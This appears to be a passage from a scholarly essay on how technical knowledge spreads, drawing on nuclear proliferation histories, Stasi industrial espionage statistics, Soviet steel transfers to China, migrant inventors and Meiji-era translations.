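| Soviet Union | Detailed documents on the American bomb, but none of its makers | 1945–49 (4 years) |
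| Britain | More than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, but few documents | 1947–52 (5 years) |
| France | Some scientists with wartime experience of producing the material | 1955–60 (5 years) |
| China | Soviet equipment and training, but little about the bomb itself | About 1955–64 (9 years) |
| South Africa | Staff trained in American and European laboratories | 1971–79 (8 years) |
| Pakistan | Enrichment know-how from the Netherlands; reportedly a Chinese bomb design | From about 1974; date of first weapon unclear |
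| Iraq | Much equipment and published information, but few skilled people | No weapon by 1991 |
| Libya | A uranium enrichment kit and bomb blueprints | No weapon by 2003 |

The Soviet Union obtained secret documents from the Manhattan Project, but nobody who had worked on that project joined the Soviet one. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945. This was a small part of what the Soviets collected. Yakov Terletsky, a Soviet physicist quoted in *Notes on Dark Sun*, found about 10,000 pages of secret reports, mostly American, in the safes of the Soviet secret police after the war.

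Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, chose to copy the American bomb because that seemed safest. The work still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Officials questioned his request for 70 people, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton recalled that his staff had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. The hardest problems were in manufacturing, which his scientists knew little about, and in 1948 the government sent an experienced mechanical engineer to run it. The documents, together with an official history that the American government published in 1945, did help by giving the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

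Britain could draw on members of its wartime team who had worked in many of Los Alamos's divisions, some in central roles. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, also called the McMahon Act, ended the collaboration. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, notes that the act forbade open discussion even of some basic measurements in nuclear physics. The British had left their written records behind under an earlier agreement, so they compiled a manual from memory. Fuchs was the most useful contributor. He remembered the work unusually well because he had been passing information about it to the Soviet Union, and, unlike his colleagues, he had taken papers with him.

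The manual described the finished bomb clearly but gave much less detail on how to make its parts. In 1944 planners had imagined a British atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, with over 1,000 of them on the weapon alone. The bomb Britain tested that year differed from the one it had set out to copy.

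The McMahon Act was only one reason Britain needed five years. Other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff, and Britain had less to spend than the United States on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium a bomb needs. Even with full American help, building the plants would have taken some years. So if Britain would have started at the same time without the Act, the Act delayed it by less than five years. That delay included any time the British spent repeating experiments whose results were on file at Los Alamos.

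China had help with almost everything except the weapon. The Soviet Union trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers and supplied a reactor, but broke a promise to hand over a prototype bomb. Soviet weapons experts said so little that their hosts remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When they left in 1960 they shredded their papers, but the Chinese pieced together some useful data. Several hundred thousand people worked on China's programme, including tens of thousands of peasants who learned to prospect for uranium.

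These comparisons are rough because the times include producing the fissile material as well as designing the bomb. The times also depend on how urgently each government wanted the weapon, and the Soviet Union was rebuilding after a devastating war. MacKenzie and Spinardi refuse to estimate how long the design work takes. Still, the record suggests that the skill matters most at the start. Of the four countries that followed the United States from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, three made that step faster than the Americans had, and by then each had experienced designers of its own.

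### Failure at Livermore and success abroad

The second American weapons laboratory, founded in September 1952 at Livermore in California, comes closer to separating the effect of documents from that of skill. It could use the national stock of fissile material, and staff with the right clearance could read everything Los Alamos had recorded, but few of them had designed a weapon. Its core was about 40 people from Berkeley, half of them physicists who had recently finished their doctorates.

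Livermore's first two nuclear tests, in the spring of 1953, both failed. After the first, the tower that had held the device was still standing. Livermore did not have a successful test until March 1955.

Livermore deliberately chose not to copy Los Alamos, so its failure did not test whether Los Alamos's files were sufficient to reproduce the old design. This makes the case weaker evidence than it looks for Dennis's claim that good people with full access to documents can still fail. Relations between the two laboratories were also bad, which made it harder for Livermore to ask for advice.

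Foreign programmes had much poorer access to American records, yet their first tests all seem to have worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against a strong version of their thesis. If only the original laboratory could teach design skill, some of these tests should have failed.

The people running each of those programmes did know that an atomic bomb could be made, which the Americans had not known in 1942. Before Hiroshima the Soviet government funded only modest research, and afterwards it gave the bomb top priority. Britain's test in 1952 weakened a French belief that only a superpower could build a bomb, and China's in 1964 suggested that a country need not be highly industrialised to do so. No secrecy law could have hidden that the bomb was possible once the United States had used it.

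### Three physicists and the open literature

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment, named for the fear that an unknown number of further countries might get the bomb (National Security Archive, 2025). The laboratory asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible weapon using only unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them the following year. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody would give away an answer through a facial expression.

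The experiment was supposed to last a year but took about three years and roughly three person-years of work. Afterwards a Livermore official told the participants that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about the same size as Hiroshima's.

This is strong evidence that able physicists could work out a design without a teacher, even in the 1960s. But James Frank, the weapons designer who introduced their briefings, ranked these physicists in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates and doubted that any three physicists would have done as well. They also didn't build anything, and they assumed that their imaginary country had the workshops and explosives plants it needed. They estimated that the plants to produce the fissile material would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run.

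The three students also had help that a real newcomer would lack. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), they described each test they wanted to run in writing, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back. A country working alone would have had to do each experiment itself, with inexperienced staff, and could not have been sure that the result was right. Much of what the Soviet and British teams found difficult was this kind of experimental work.

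The experiment therefore conflicts less with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument than it first appears to. Good physicists can recover much of the design from books, but manufacturing takes a large staff who learn by doing. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. "Uninvention" on this view means making the bomb slow and expensive to recover. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons programme, which also involves its materials, institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons.

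### Centrifuges without foreign help

Fissile material is usually a bigger obstacle to building a bomb than the design. The gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium for reactors or bombs, has become the usual way to make this material. The United States tried to reclassify centrifuge research in 1960, but by then, according to *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), people outside the country had made all the key advances. The new rule required Americans to have a security clearance for work that scientists in Europe could pursue more freely.

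Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT who had advised the State Department, examined the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries for *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). Kemp also read formerly secret American and British government studies and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. According to *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, by Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Kemp found that 13 of the 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help, and that several others could have done so. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) puts the study's count at 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with very modest technical resources and staff.

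Kemp concludes that nearly any state could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help and without materials that exporters could control. Technology was a barrier at first, but it faded in the 1970s and 1980s because ordinary industry improved while the basic machine stayed the same. He therefore thinks governments rely too heavily on "supply-side" controls, which restrict access to technology, and should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons.

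He doesn't recommend abolishing the controls. They force a state to develop its own machines and find its own mistakes, as Iran had to do when its technicians assembled rotors with bare hands. They also help keep high-performance centrifuges out of reach and limit other routes to the bomb.

The count of 13 probably understates how hard the task would be for an average country, because governments that expected to fail had little reason to try. It also measures only the ability to enrich uranium, which is far short of having a weapon. Still, 13 cases are too many to dismiss as exceptions, and controls on equipment can do little to stop a state that can make its own.

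### Khan's transfers to Pakistan and Libya

Pakistan took the quicker route of learning from foreign machines. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, stole information while working in the Netherlands for the European enrichment consortium URENCO and used it in Pakistan's weapons programme. Pakistan had both the documents and a person who had seen the technology in use.

China also reportedly gave Pakistan a proven bomb design and, in 1982, enough enriched uranium for two bombs. Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master the design. One American official compared the design to a recipe, which doesn't guarantee a good cake at the first attempt. Dennis judges that China's help did little to speed up Pakistan's programme, though nobody knows how long the programme would have taken without it.

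Khan later sold nuclear technology to other governments. In 1997 Libya bought a complete kit for an industrial-scale enrichment plant from his network, and it also received bomb blueprints. Hymans writes that when Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Dennis asks who in Libya could have used the equipment. Even if Khan had delivered everything he promised, Libya would have depended on him for the skills to assemble a weapon.

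Libya and Pakistan differed in many other ways, so comparing them does not show that Khan's presence made the difference. Iraq is a useful third case because its government was much more determined than Libya's. It spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s, searched the published literature thoroughly and bought a great deal of advanced equipment from Western companies. Foreign authorities intercepted some purchases, but MacKenzie and Spinardi report that Iraq's main weakness was a shortage of skilled people. The IAEA estimated in 1997 that Iraq's enrichment work, if uninterrupted, might have produced enough material for a bomb by 1994 at the earliest.

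Successful programmes usually trained their own specialists. Carrigan finds that they almost never recruited foreigners for important work, but often sent their first generation of scientists abroad to train and then brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one of them later ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Board. Most of this training concerned peaceful uses of nuclear energy, so a ban on teaching weapons design would not have covered it.

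Foreign experts could also be a liability to a government that couldn't judge them. In 1948 President Perón of Argentina gave a secret fusion programme to Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist with no peer-reviewed publications. Perón later announced that Richter had succeeded, but it soon emerged that Richter had misread his results.

Training foreign scientists sometimes hinders their home country's nuclear weapons programme. Many young Yugoslav scientists trained in the West from the early 1950s, while Tito was seeking a nuclear weapon. Thousands of Yugoslav scientists and engineers eventually left for better careers in the West, including key members of his original nuclear team, and some who stayed opposed the project. A ban on visiting scientists would have prevented Khan's theft, but it might also have kept these people at home and working for Tito.

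### Why later programmes took longer

Hymans finds that bomb programmes became slower as the technology aged, which suggests that technology was not the main obstacle. He counts 17 projects since the 1940s in which a country's leaders clearly committed themselves to building a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later have done so, and they took about 17 years. If the starting date made no difference, all seven failures would fall among the later projects by chance only about once in 160 times.

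Hymans blames the slowdown on bad management. The early programmes mostly left technical decisions to scientists and engineers, while many later leaders gave orders on technical matters and promoted people for loyalty. Lack of money is a poor explanation, since the countries that succeeded were on average poorer per head when they started ($3,773, against $5,520 for those that failed). He also doubts that export controls and inspections caused most of the slowdown. They were weak until the early 1990s, about 20 years after it began, and inspectors had missed Iraq's large programme before the 1991 war.

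Hymans uses China to show how much management can matter. General Nie Rongzhen protected his experts from Mao's politics and tested a bomb three years ahead of the original target. Two years later the Cultural Revolution began, and Hymans thinks it would have stopped a slower programme for a decade.

There are two reasons for caution. Bad management is easy to find in a project that has already failed. The kind of country that tried also changed over time, with most of the early projects in developed countries and most of the later ones elsewhere. If capable states increasingly chose not to try, the average programme would have become slower even if governments had not changed how they ran programmes. Still, Kemp's view is closer to Hymans's than one would expect from his numbers. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says the hard part now is knowing how to run a research and development programme,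 and he names Libya and possibly Iraq as states whose own institutions held them back.

Refusing to share know-how probably delayed capable states by years rather than decades. The Soviet Union, Britain and France went from start to first test in four or five years, and they would have needed some of that time even with help. Long delays occurred where a government lacked skilled people or used them badly. Export controls could lengthen those delays, because staff who cannot repair a machine or build a replacement have to wait for another supplier.

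### Political decisions not to build

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Nautilus counted nine in March 2026. South Africa also built weapons but dismantled them in the early 1990s.

Failed programmes explain only a small part of that gap. At most seven countries have made a serious attempt without getting a bomb, counting Iran, whose outcome Hymans left open. A United Nations panel estimated in 2004 that about 40 states could build one within a few years if they chose to. If that is right, at least 23 capable states never made a serious attempt. Hymans thinks the panel's figure is much too high, but states that never seriously tried would outnumber those that failed at any figure above 24. Italy and Sweden, both included in Kemp's study, developed centrifuges independently and went no further.

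Kemp suggests that most such states valued their economic and security ties with countries opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, and were content to know they could build a weapon later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, let them make a legal commitment not to build one. Jenkins writes that only nine states are known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear work after joining, and that all but Iraq and Syria chose or agreed to stop well short of a weapon.

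Technical difficulty may have influenced some of these decisions. A government is more likely to give up a project that would take ten years and might be discovered than one it could finish in a year. Delay also gives leaders more time to change course. Libya had owned Khan's equipment for six years when Gaddafi abandoned the programme.

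## The Stasi files: industrial espionage measured

East Germany stole enough industrial secrets for the value of the thefts to be estimated, which isn't possible for stolen bomb documents because too few countries have tried to build a bomb. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, logged each piece of information that arrived from the West, and by luck the database survived the regime's collapse. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson 2020) uses it to estimate how much the thefts raised productivity in East German industry.

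### The Stasi's science and technology sector

Almost half of the agents the Stasi planted in the West sought scientific and technical secrets, according to *Seduced by Secrets* (2008), a history by Kristie Macrakis. They worked for the foreign intelligence service's Sector for Science and Technology, which had about 260 full-time staff by the end of 1988. One department covered energy, biology and chemistry, another covered electronics, and a third covered machinery and embargoed goods. A fourth evaluated what the other three collected. Most informants were engineers or scientists in mid-level jobs, such as Peter Köhler at Texas Instruments.

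East German firms told the Stasi what they wanted. The Stasi did so much business with the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena that it opened a branch office there. In November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of Zeiss asked the Stasi for samples of the one-megabit memory chip and documents about it. The deliveries that Macrakis traced began 18 months later, in May 1988, and the Stasi recorded the request as partly met.

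### From keywords to productivity

The database lists 189,725 pieces of information that arrived between 1968 and 1989, and the statistical analysis starts in 1970. Half of the 2,968 informants delivered four items or fewer, while the 20 most productive, fewer than 1% of informants, supplied 22% of the items.

Stasi evaluators tagged each item with an average of between five and six keywords. Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and assigned those they could to 16 industries. An item tagged "chemistry" and "epoxy resin" counted towards chemicals, plastics and electronics, because all three use the resin. A file on excavators did not count towards any industry, because "excavator" was not among the 2,000 keywords. They matched 151,627 items to at least one industry, and about two-thirds of these concerned computers and electronics.

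They then needed to measure how well each industry used its resources. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. If output per worker rises by 9% and capital per worker by 12%, and capital accounts for a third of output, then the extra capital explains 4 percentage points of the growth and the other 5 are TFP growth.

The main equation, which Glitz and Meyersson's working paper (2017) sets out in full, is in slightly simplified notation:

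G(j, t+3) − G(j, t) = ρ·S(j, t) + η·R(j, t) − θ·G(j, t) + λ(j) + π(t) + ε(j, t)

- G is the log gap: the natural logarithm of West German TFP divided by East German TFP in industry j.
- S is the number of stolen items received in the three years up to t, per million euros of the industry's East German output.
- R is West German patent applications minus East German ones, each per million euros of output. It stands in for research spending, for which there are no consistent figures.
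- λ covers whatever is constant about an industry, and π whatever affects all industries alike in a given year.
- ε is everything else.

In the equation, ρ is negative if industries that had recently received more stolen information than usual narrowed their gap with the West over the next three years, allowing for their own research and for how far behind they already were.

### The size of the effect

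The published estimate of ρ is −0.052, according to Glitz and Meyersson's online appendix. One standard deviation of S, a typical difference between industries or periods, is 1.40 items per million euros. Multiplying the two gives −0.073, so an extra 1.40 items per million euros cut the log gap by 7.3 percentage points.

Suppose a West German industry is 2.5 times as productive as its East German counterpart. The log gap is ln 2.5, or 0.916. Subtracting 0.073 leaves 0.843, which corresponds to a ratio of 2.32. The East German industry has risen from 40% of the West German level to 43%.

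The effect was larger over the whole period. Glitz and Meyersson calculate that without espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if the actual level was 40% of West Germany's, it would have been 34.7% without espionage. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as a gain of about 15% over the level without espionage (1 ÷ 0.867 ≈ 1.15).

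A rough calculation with average figures shows how the smaller number leads to the larger one. The average industry received 1.52 items per million euros every three years. Without them, its log gap would have been 1.52 × 0.052 = 0.079 larger after the first three years. Industries that are further behind also catch up faster, and the published estimate of θ, 0.564, means that 56% of any extra gap closes within three years. The extra gap therefore grows ever more slowly, from 0.079 to 0.114, 0.129, 0.135 and finally 0.138 after 15 years. East Germany's relative productivity would then have been about 13% lower.

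The same arithmetic implies that East Germany had to keep stealing to keep its advantage. If the stealing had stopped, more than half of the benefit would have disappeared within three years. Errors in the productivity data would make this loss look faster than it was, because a gap overstated in one year tends to look narrower later.

East German TFP grew by only about 1.3% a year in the average industry, so the 15% advantage can also be read as a delay of roughly 11 years. The delay is this long partly because the economy was improving so slowly.

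The working paper's totals are much smaller and should not be combined with the published ones.

| | Working paper, 2017 | Published article, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the log gap from one standard deviation more information | 6.9 points | 7.3 points |
| East-to-West productivity without espionage | About 6% lower | 13.3% lower |
| Gain to East Germany | 4.6 billion euros in 1988 | About 10 billion euros a year |

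The 6% figure is converted from the 2017 abstract, which says that the average productivity gap, 189% in 1989, would have been "6.3 percentage points larger" without the espionage. But the gap was calculated in logarithms, so the ratio of West German to East German industrial productivity would have been 6.3% larger. It would have been 3.07 instead of 2.89, which makes the gap 207%.

The first row of the table hardly changed between the versions, so most of the difference comes from how Glitz and Meyersson simulated an East Germany without spies. The 2017 version used a smaller effect, estimated from East German growth alone, and assumed that firms without stolen secrets would have done more research themselves. The published simulations for individual industries use the full effect from the main equation. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary by the Barcelona School of Economics,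 gives 9.5% from another version. Reasonable choices about the simulation can therefore halve or double the total.

### Checks on cause and effect

Stolen information and productivity could move together for other reasons. A burst of West German inventions would widen the productivity gap and also give spies more to steal, making espionage look less useful than it was. The bias would run the other way if the Stasi had concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson tried to avoid these biases with two instruments, variables that change the flow of information but should have no other connection with the gap.

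One instrument uses the informants who were already active in 1970. Glitz and Meyersson took what each informant delivered that year, by industry, and predicted later deliveries as if the mix of industries had never changed. The predictions follow the actual flow closely because a chemist at a chemical company could not easily switch to stealing chip designs, but they do not reflect later changes in the Stasi's priorities.

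The other instrument uses informants who had delivered more than 20 items a year and then suddenly stopped. Some had probably retired or lost their jobs, and others had been exposed or feared exposure. Industries that lost such a source therefore received less information for reasons mostly unrelated to their prospects. The method would mislead if West German counterintelligence had cracked down specifically in industries that were about to advance quickly, but Glitz and Meyersson know of no evidence that it did.

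In the published appendix, the two instruments give effects of −0.072 and −0.120, both larger than the main estimate but imprecise, because there are only 16 industries. If espionage had no effect, chance would produce estimates this strong about 15% of the time, compared with about 1% for the main result. These estimates make it less likely that the main result is spurious, but they don't establish how large the effect is.

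In the 2017 paper, Glitz and Meyersson also ran a placebo test, replacing East Germany with 18 other countries, including France, Japan and the United States, that received none of the Stasi's information. If the flow of secrets merely tracked West German innovation, it should also have predicted changes in these countries' productivity gaps with West Germany. Only Luxembourg's result came near statistical significance, and it had the opposite sign from East Germany's. For output per worker, the pooled estimate for all 18 countries was −0.015, compared with −0.038 for East Germany. This is reassuring but not decisive, because the pooled estimate's margin of error includes the East German figure.

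The result also depends on how one measures the flow. It holds when the items are divided by the industry's output three years earlier, so a single bad year for output did not produce it. But with a simple count of items, or items per worker, the effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Over five years instead of three, the effect shrinks to −0.034 and is no longer statistically significant.

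### Which secrets helped, and which industries

Most of the benefit from the Stasi's industrial espionage seems to have come from a few very good items. From 1980 the Stasi graded much of what it received, and it rated only 2.8% of the graded items "very valuable". In the working paper, an item with this rating had roughly 70 times the effect of an average item. The grades were an imperfect guide, since items rated "valuable", one step down, had no detectable effect, while some of the lowest-rated items did. Still, the general conclusion is the same in the published article, and it suggests that a country protecting its know-how would gain more from guarding a few secrets well than from guarding everything.

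Espionage also helped most where East Germany was already close to the West. The working paper splits the observations into four groups by the size of the initial gap. An extra item per million euros had an effect of −0.388 in the group closest to West Germany, and −0.128, −0.065 and −0.032 in the groups with progressively larger gaps. The last figure is indistinguishable from zero. Glitz and Meyersson explain this by absorptive capacity, meaning that engineers who nearly understood a technology could use stolen information about it.

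Diminishing returns could also explain this pattern. Most of the industries with the narrowest gaps, such as food, mining, fuel and power, received few stolen items for their size. If the first few items are the most useful, each would count for more in these industries even if their engineers were no better at using them. The results cannot separate the two explanations.

Electronics was the Stasi's main target. According to the working paper, the TFP gap there grew from 376% in 1972 to 416% in 1989, and would have reached 562% without espionage. This means West German electronics was about 5.2 times as productive as East German electronics in 1989, and would have been 6.6 times as productive without espionage. The 562% is probably too high, because the simulation gives an item about electronics the same effect as any other item. The paper itself finds that items did little where the gap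 was widest, and electronics had one of the widest gaps.

The working paper does not find that espionage was most valuable where the Western embargo had cut off imports. Factories there had a greater need for secrets, but a stolen manual may be more useful to a factory that can also buy the machine it describes, which could have offset this.

### Research at home and Macrakis's objection

Industries that received more stolen information later filed fewer patents. By the published estimate, one standard deviation more information meant about 0.2 fewer patent applications per million euros of output over the next three years, a large drop compared with the East German average of 0.31. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, and a firm whose product relied on a stolen design had good reason not to publish the details. But Macrakis had reached the same conclusion from the files, where she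 found the Stasi boasting of how much research spending it had saved.

Macrakis considered the programme a failure. In her view, the Stasi overestimated the power of secrets to solve problems, and the secrecy of espionage clashed with the openness that science needs. The programme had early successes, such as copying the IBM 360 computer, but she told *Science* (in remarks reposted by the security news site OODA Loop) that easy access to secrets had discouraged investment in research. When East Germany tried to make its own advanced memory chips in the 1980s, it needed far more spies and embargoed equipment than before, and she called the result "a fiasco". *Out of Sight* (2008), a study of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of East Germany's most capable spies, also questions the Stasi's reputation for success.

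Glitz and Meyersson call the programme a success, comparing East Germany with how it would have done without espionage. Macrakis compares it with what its leaders were trying to achieve. They hardly disagree about electronics, since even in the working paper the gap widened despite more than 100,000 stolen items. Meyersson told *Science* that espionage is "a way to keep up", but not to become a world leader.

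Their equation also cannot test her main claim. A culture of secrecy that damaged science throughout the economy would have held back all industries at once, and the term π removes anything that affects them all alike. Damage that took ten years to appear would be just as hard to detect, because the data follow each industry for three years at a time. The 13.3% is therefore the benefit of the stolen information before subtracting any such damage.

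### Documents, samples and explanations

The study measures how much East German industry gained from leaks, but not how much the embargo or West German counterintelligence achieved. No government could have stopped every informant. The study also leaves out defence, the embargo's main concern, although "military technology" was the second most common keyword in the database.

It also does not show whether East German engineers learned more from documents or from people's explanations. A sample chip and a set of notes each count as one item. Most informants kept their jobs in the West, so they could not correct East German engineers' mistakes in person, as Checkhov did in Glasgow. The most prolific, code-named Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and presumably sent papers rather than practical know-how. This suggests that engineers with enough skill could gain a good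 deal from documents and samples alone.

But many informants were engineers who could pick out the important pages and explain them. Firms could also request information they were missing, though the process was slow. Zeiss waited 18 months for its first memory-chip material, while a British physicist with a question about lasers could telephone the person who had built one.

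## Statistical studies of migrants, manuals and job changes

The Stasi's records do not show how much East German engineers gained from explanations rather than documents. To measure each channel separately, economists have looked for historical accidents in which a recipient had access to one but not another. The clearest example comes from Chinese steelmaking.

### Soviet steel plants with and without teachers

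In the 1950s the Soviet Union set out to build copies of whole Soviet factories in China. The program was called the 156 Projects, although only 139 went ahead, and it included 20 steel complexes with 304 plants. Each plant was to receive Soviet machines, blueprints, and experts who would spend about three years teaching its engineers, supervisors and technicians. Fires, floods and railway accidents delayed the machines, and many experts had to wait while their translators learned Chinese. Meanwhile the plants started up with old Chinese equipment. In July 1960, as the alliance was breaking down, the Soviet Union stopped the deliveries and recalled its experts, who took their papers with them.

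Luck largely determined what each plant had received by then. Plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were all meant to be copies of the same works in Volgograd. A fire destroyed the furnace built for Taiyuan. The experts reached Baotou in 1958, but had to go home before they got to Tangshan. A Western visitor in the early 1960s found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan, which had the same modern equipment, workers were copying Soviet products "without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount. Taiyuan was still using its old furnaces.

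Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, tracked all 304 plants until 2000 using internal reports from China's Steel Association. Before the transfers, the three groups had been similar in output, staffing and distance from coal.

| What the plant had received by July 1960 | Plants | Steel output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and training | 98 | Above machines-only plants by 8% after 2 years, 19% after 20 and 49% after 40 |
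| Machines only | 91 | Up to 12% above plants with neither, after 7 years; no clear difference after 20 |
| Neither | 115 | Mostly flat |

Machines alone gave a plant an advantage for roughly as long as they were modern. By the late 1960s the Soviet furnaces were obsolete, and plants that had also received training were much more likely to replace them with newer types. These plants also developed a steelmaking process that blows oxygen through molten iron, while China had very little contact with foreign industry. Plants that had received only machines were no more likely to do either than plants that had received nothing.

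Some of what the Soviet experts taught was simple. They showed workers how to sample molten iron and find its composition in two minutes instead of 50, which left time to correct a bad batch. They also taught engineers to service machines before they broke down. A manager could have read about both practices, and the experts also brought designs and technical data. The study therefore measures the combined effect of tacit skill and some codified knowledge.

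No plant received training without machines, so the results don't show what teaching would have achieved with old equipment. Chinese managers had reasons to exaggerate their output, but other steelmakers checked the internal reports, and customers could compare the recorded deliveries with what arrived. Across all the projects, not only those in steel, firms that had received training produced about 42% more value added in 1985 than firms that had received only machines.

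### Refugees who took their trades with them

Unlike the Soviet experts, who were ordered to China by their government, the Huguenots left home against their government's orders. They were French Protestants who fled after Louis XIV outlawed their religion in 1685. About 200,000 left, although the penalties included life imprisonment, slavery and death. Between 16,000 and 20,000 settled in Brandenburg-Prussia, a poor state of about 1.5 million people. They brought the stocking loom, new ways of dyeing cloth, and cotton printing. The Prussian government lent some of them money to open workshops, often on condition that they trained local apprentices.

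*Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology* (Hornung, 2014) uses Prussia's unusually good records to compare the Huguenot share of each town's population in 1700 with the performance of its textile workshops in 1802. The data cover 750 workshops, although some lack the figures needed for the full comparison. For each extra percentage point of Huguenots in the population, a town's workshops produced about 1.5% more from the same labour, looms and materials. Huguenots made up 5.8% of the population in the average town that took them in, which implies a gain of about 9% a century later.

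Because the Huguenots might have chosen promising towns, Hornung used each town's losses in the Thirty Years' War to predict where they settled. Prussia's rulers had steered them towards places that war and plague had emptied. The resulting estimates are as large as the simple ones or larger, but they are imprecise because in most versions wartime losses predict Huguenot settlement only weakly. A comparison with other industries is more convincing. If the Huguenots had picked towns with good prospects, leather and metal workshops there should have done well too, but Hornung found no clear effect across 694 workshops outside textiles. The one exception was soap, which Huguenots had made for washing wool.

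The gains took a long time to appear. Many of the first Huguenot factories made luxuries that few Prussians could afford, and they closed when their subsidies ended. In 1802, workshops were still less productive the further they were from a Huguenot settlement, so the skills had not spread evenly in a hundred years. Prussia also gave the settlers benefits such as free houses, tax exemptions and freedom from guild rules, which may explain some of the effect.

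Under the Nazis, German and Austrian universities dismissed 93 of their 535 chemists between 1933 and 1941. Most of the 93 were Jewish, and 26 found work in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) compared 60 fields in which the émigrés took out American patents with 106 fields in which only other German chemists did. Not counting the émigrés' own patents, American inventors produced about 75 more patents a year in each émigré field after 1933 than the comparison would predict, an increase of 31%.

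The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow, so Moser and colleagues used the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they could not have been planning for an American career. This raised the estimate to 71%. However, accounting for each field's earlier trend makes the estimates smaller or less certain.

The 31% increase is hard to attribute to 26 people. Seventy-five extra patents a year in each of 60 fields makes about 4,500 a year, or more than 170 per émigré. The true number is lower because one patent can belong to several fields, but it would still be remarkable. Younger refugee chemists worked in the same fields and probably account for part of the increase. The evidence on how the effect spread is more believable. Newcomers entered the émigrés' fields, and people who had worked with the émigrés went on patenting through the 1950s, while established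 American inventors did not become more productive.

Migrants can also pass on knowledge from home without being experts themselves. *Immigrant Communities and Knowledge Spillovers*, a study of Danish-Americans, used Danish-language newspapers published in the United States and records of emigrants who temporarily returned to Denmark. It found that this flow of information mattered far more than the other channels it considered. An exit ban would do little to stop information from spreading through newspapers.

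### British inventors in French patents

Patents allow a similar comparison for France during the British bans on exporting machines. *British-French Technology Transfer from the Revolution to Louis Philippe (1791–1844)* (Nuvolari, Tortorici and Vasta, 2023) examines all 12,575 patents that France granted in those years. French law welcomed foreigners and gave a patent to whoever first introduced a foreign invention. Applicants could buy 5, 10 or 15 years of protection for 300, 800 or 1,500 francs, so a long patent suggests that its owner expected the invention to be valuable.

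French patents held by people who lived in Britain, or had recently patented there, stayed in force about two to three years longer than other French patents, after allowing for type of technology and other differences. French inventors with British connections also held longer patents, by 1 to 1.5 years.

These connections were often weak. Of the 412 connected patents, 365 qualify only because the inventor used a patent agent who had already handled a British invention. Benoît Fourneyron's famous water turbine of 1832 counts as unconnected, but his minor improvement to steam engines ten years later counts as connected because he had hired such an agent by then. Inventors who could afford a well-connected agent may have had better prospects anyway, and British inventors had little reason to pay for a French patent on a poor idea. The study shows that valuable British inventions reached France,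 but it is weaker evidence that contact with the British made French inventors better.

The dates also limit what the patents can show about British law. Nuvolari and colleagues write that Britain prohibited the emigration of skilled workers until 1843, but Parliament lifted that ban in 1824. About four-fifths of the patents granted to British residents date from 1831 or later, when only the export of machines was still restricted. That restriction did not stop inventors from taking their designs abroad. In France in 1815, for example, Humphrey Edwards patented a British steam engine that used much less fuel than James Watt's. Coal was expensive in France, which had about 300 of these engines by 1824.

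### Technical books in Japanese

Japan had much less contact with British industry than France did, and its engineers could not read most of what had been published. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, the government had Western technical books translated, and the economists Réka Juhász, Shogo Sakabe and David Weinstein have studied the effects. Translators first had to invent Japanese words for many machines and processes. Within about two decades, a Japanese reader had access to roughly as much technical writing as a German had in 1870.

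The three economists used the text of British patents to estimate how much each industry stood to gain from British technical knowledge. The industries with the most to gain grew faster than others in the same country only where people could read about the new techniques in their own language. In Japan, these industries began to grow faster than the rest only after the translations had become available.

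This is the best evidence that codified knowledge can matter to a whole economy, and it qualifies the evidence from the steel plants. A book can reach every workshop in a country, while a Soviet expert could teach in only one plant at a time. But the Meiji government also hired foreign engineers, sent students abroad and opened technical schools. These efforts would have helped the same industries at about the same time, and they produced readers who could use the books. The timing makes it likely that Japan needed the translations to progress so quickly, but not that translations alone would have been enough.

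Most of the books were on open sale, and the barrier was language, which no government had created. Japan removed that barrier by paying translators, which should discourage anyone trying to contain a technology.

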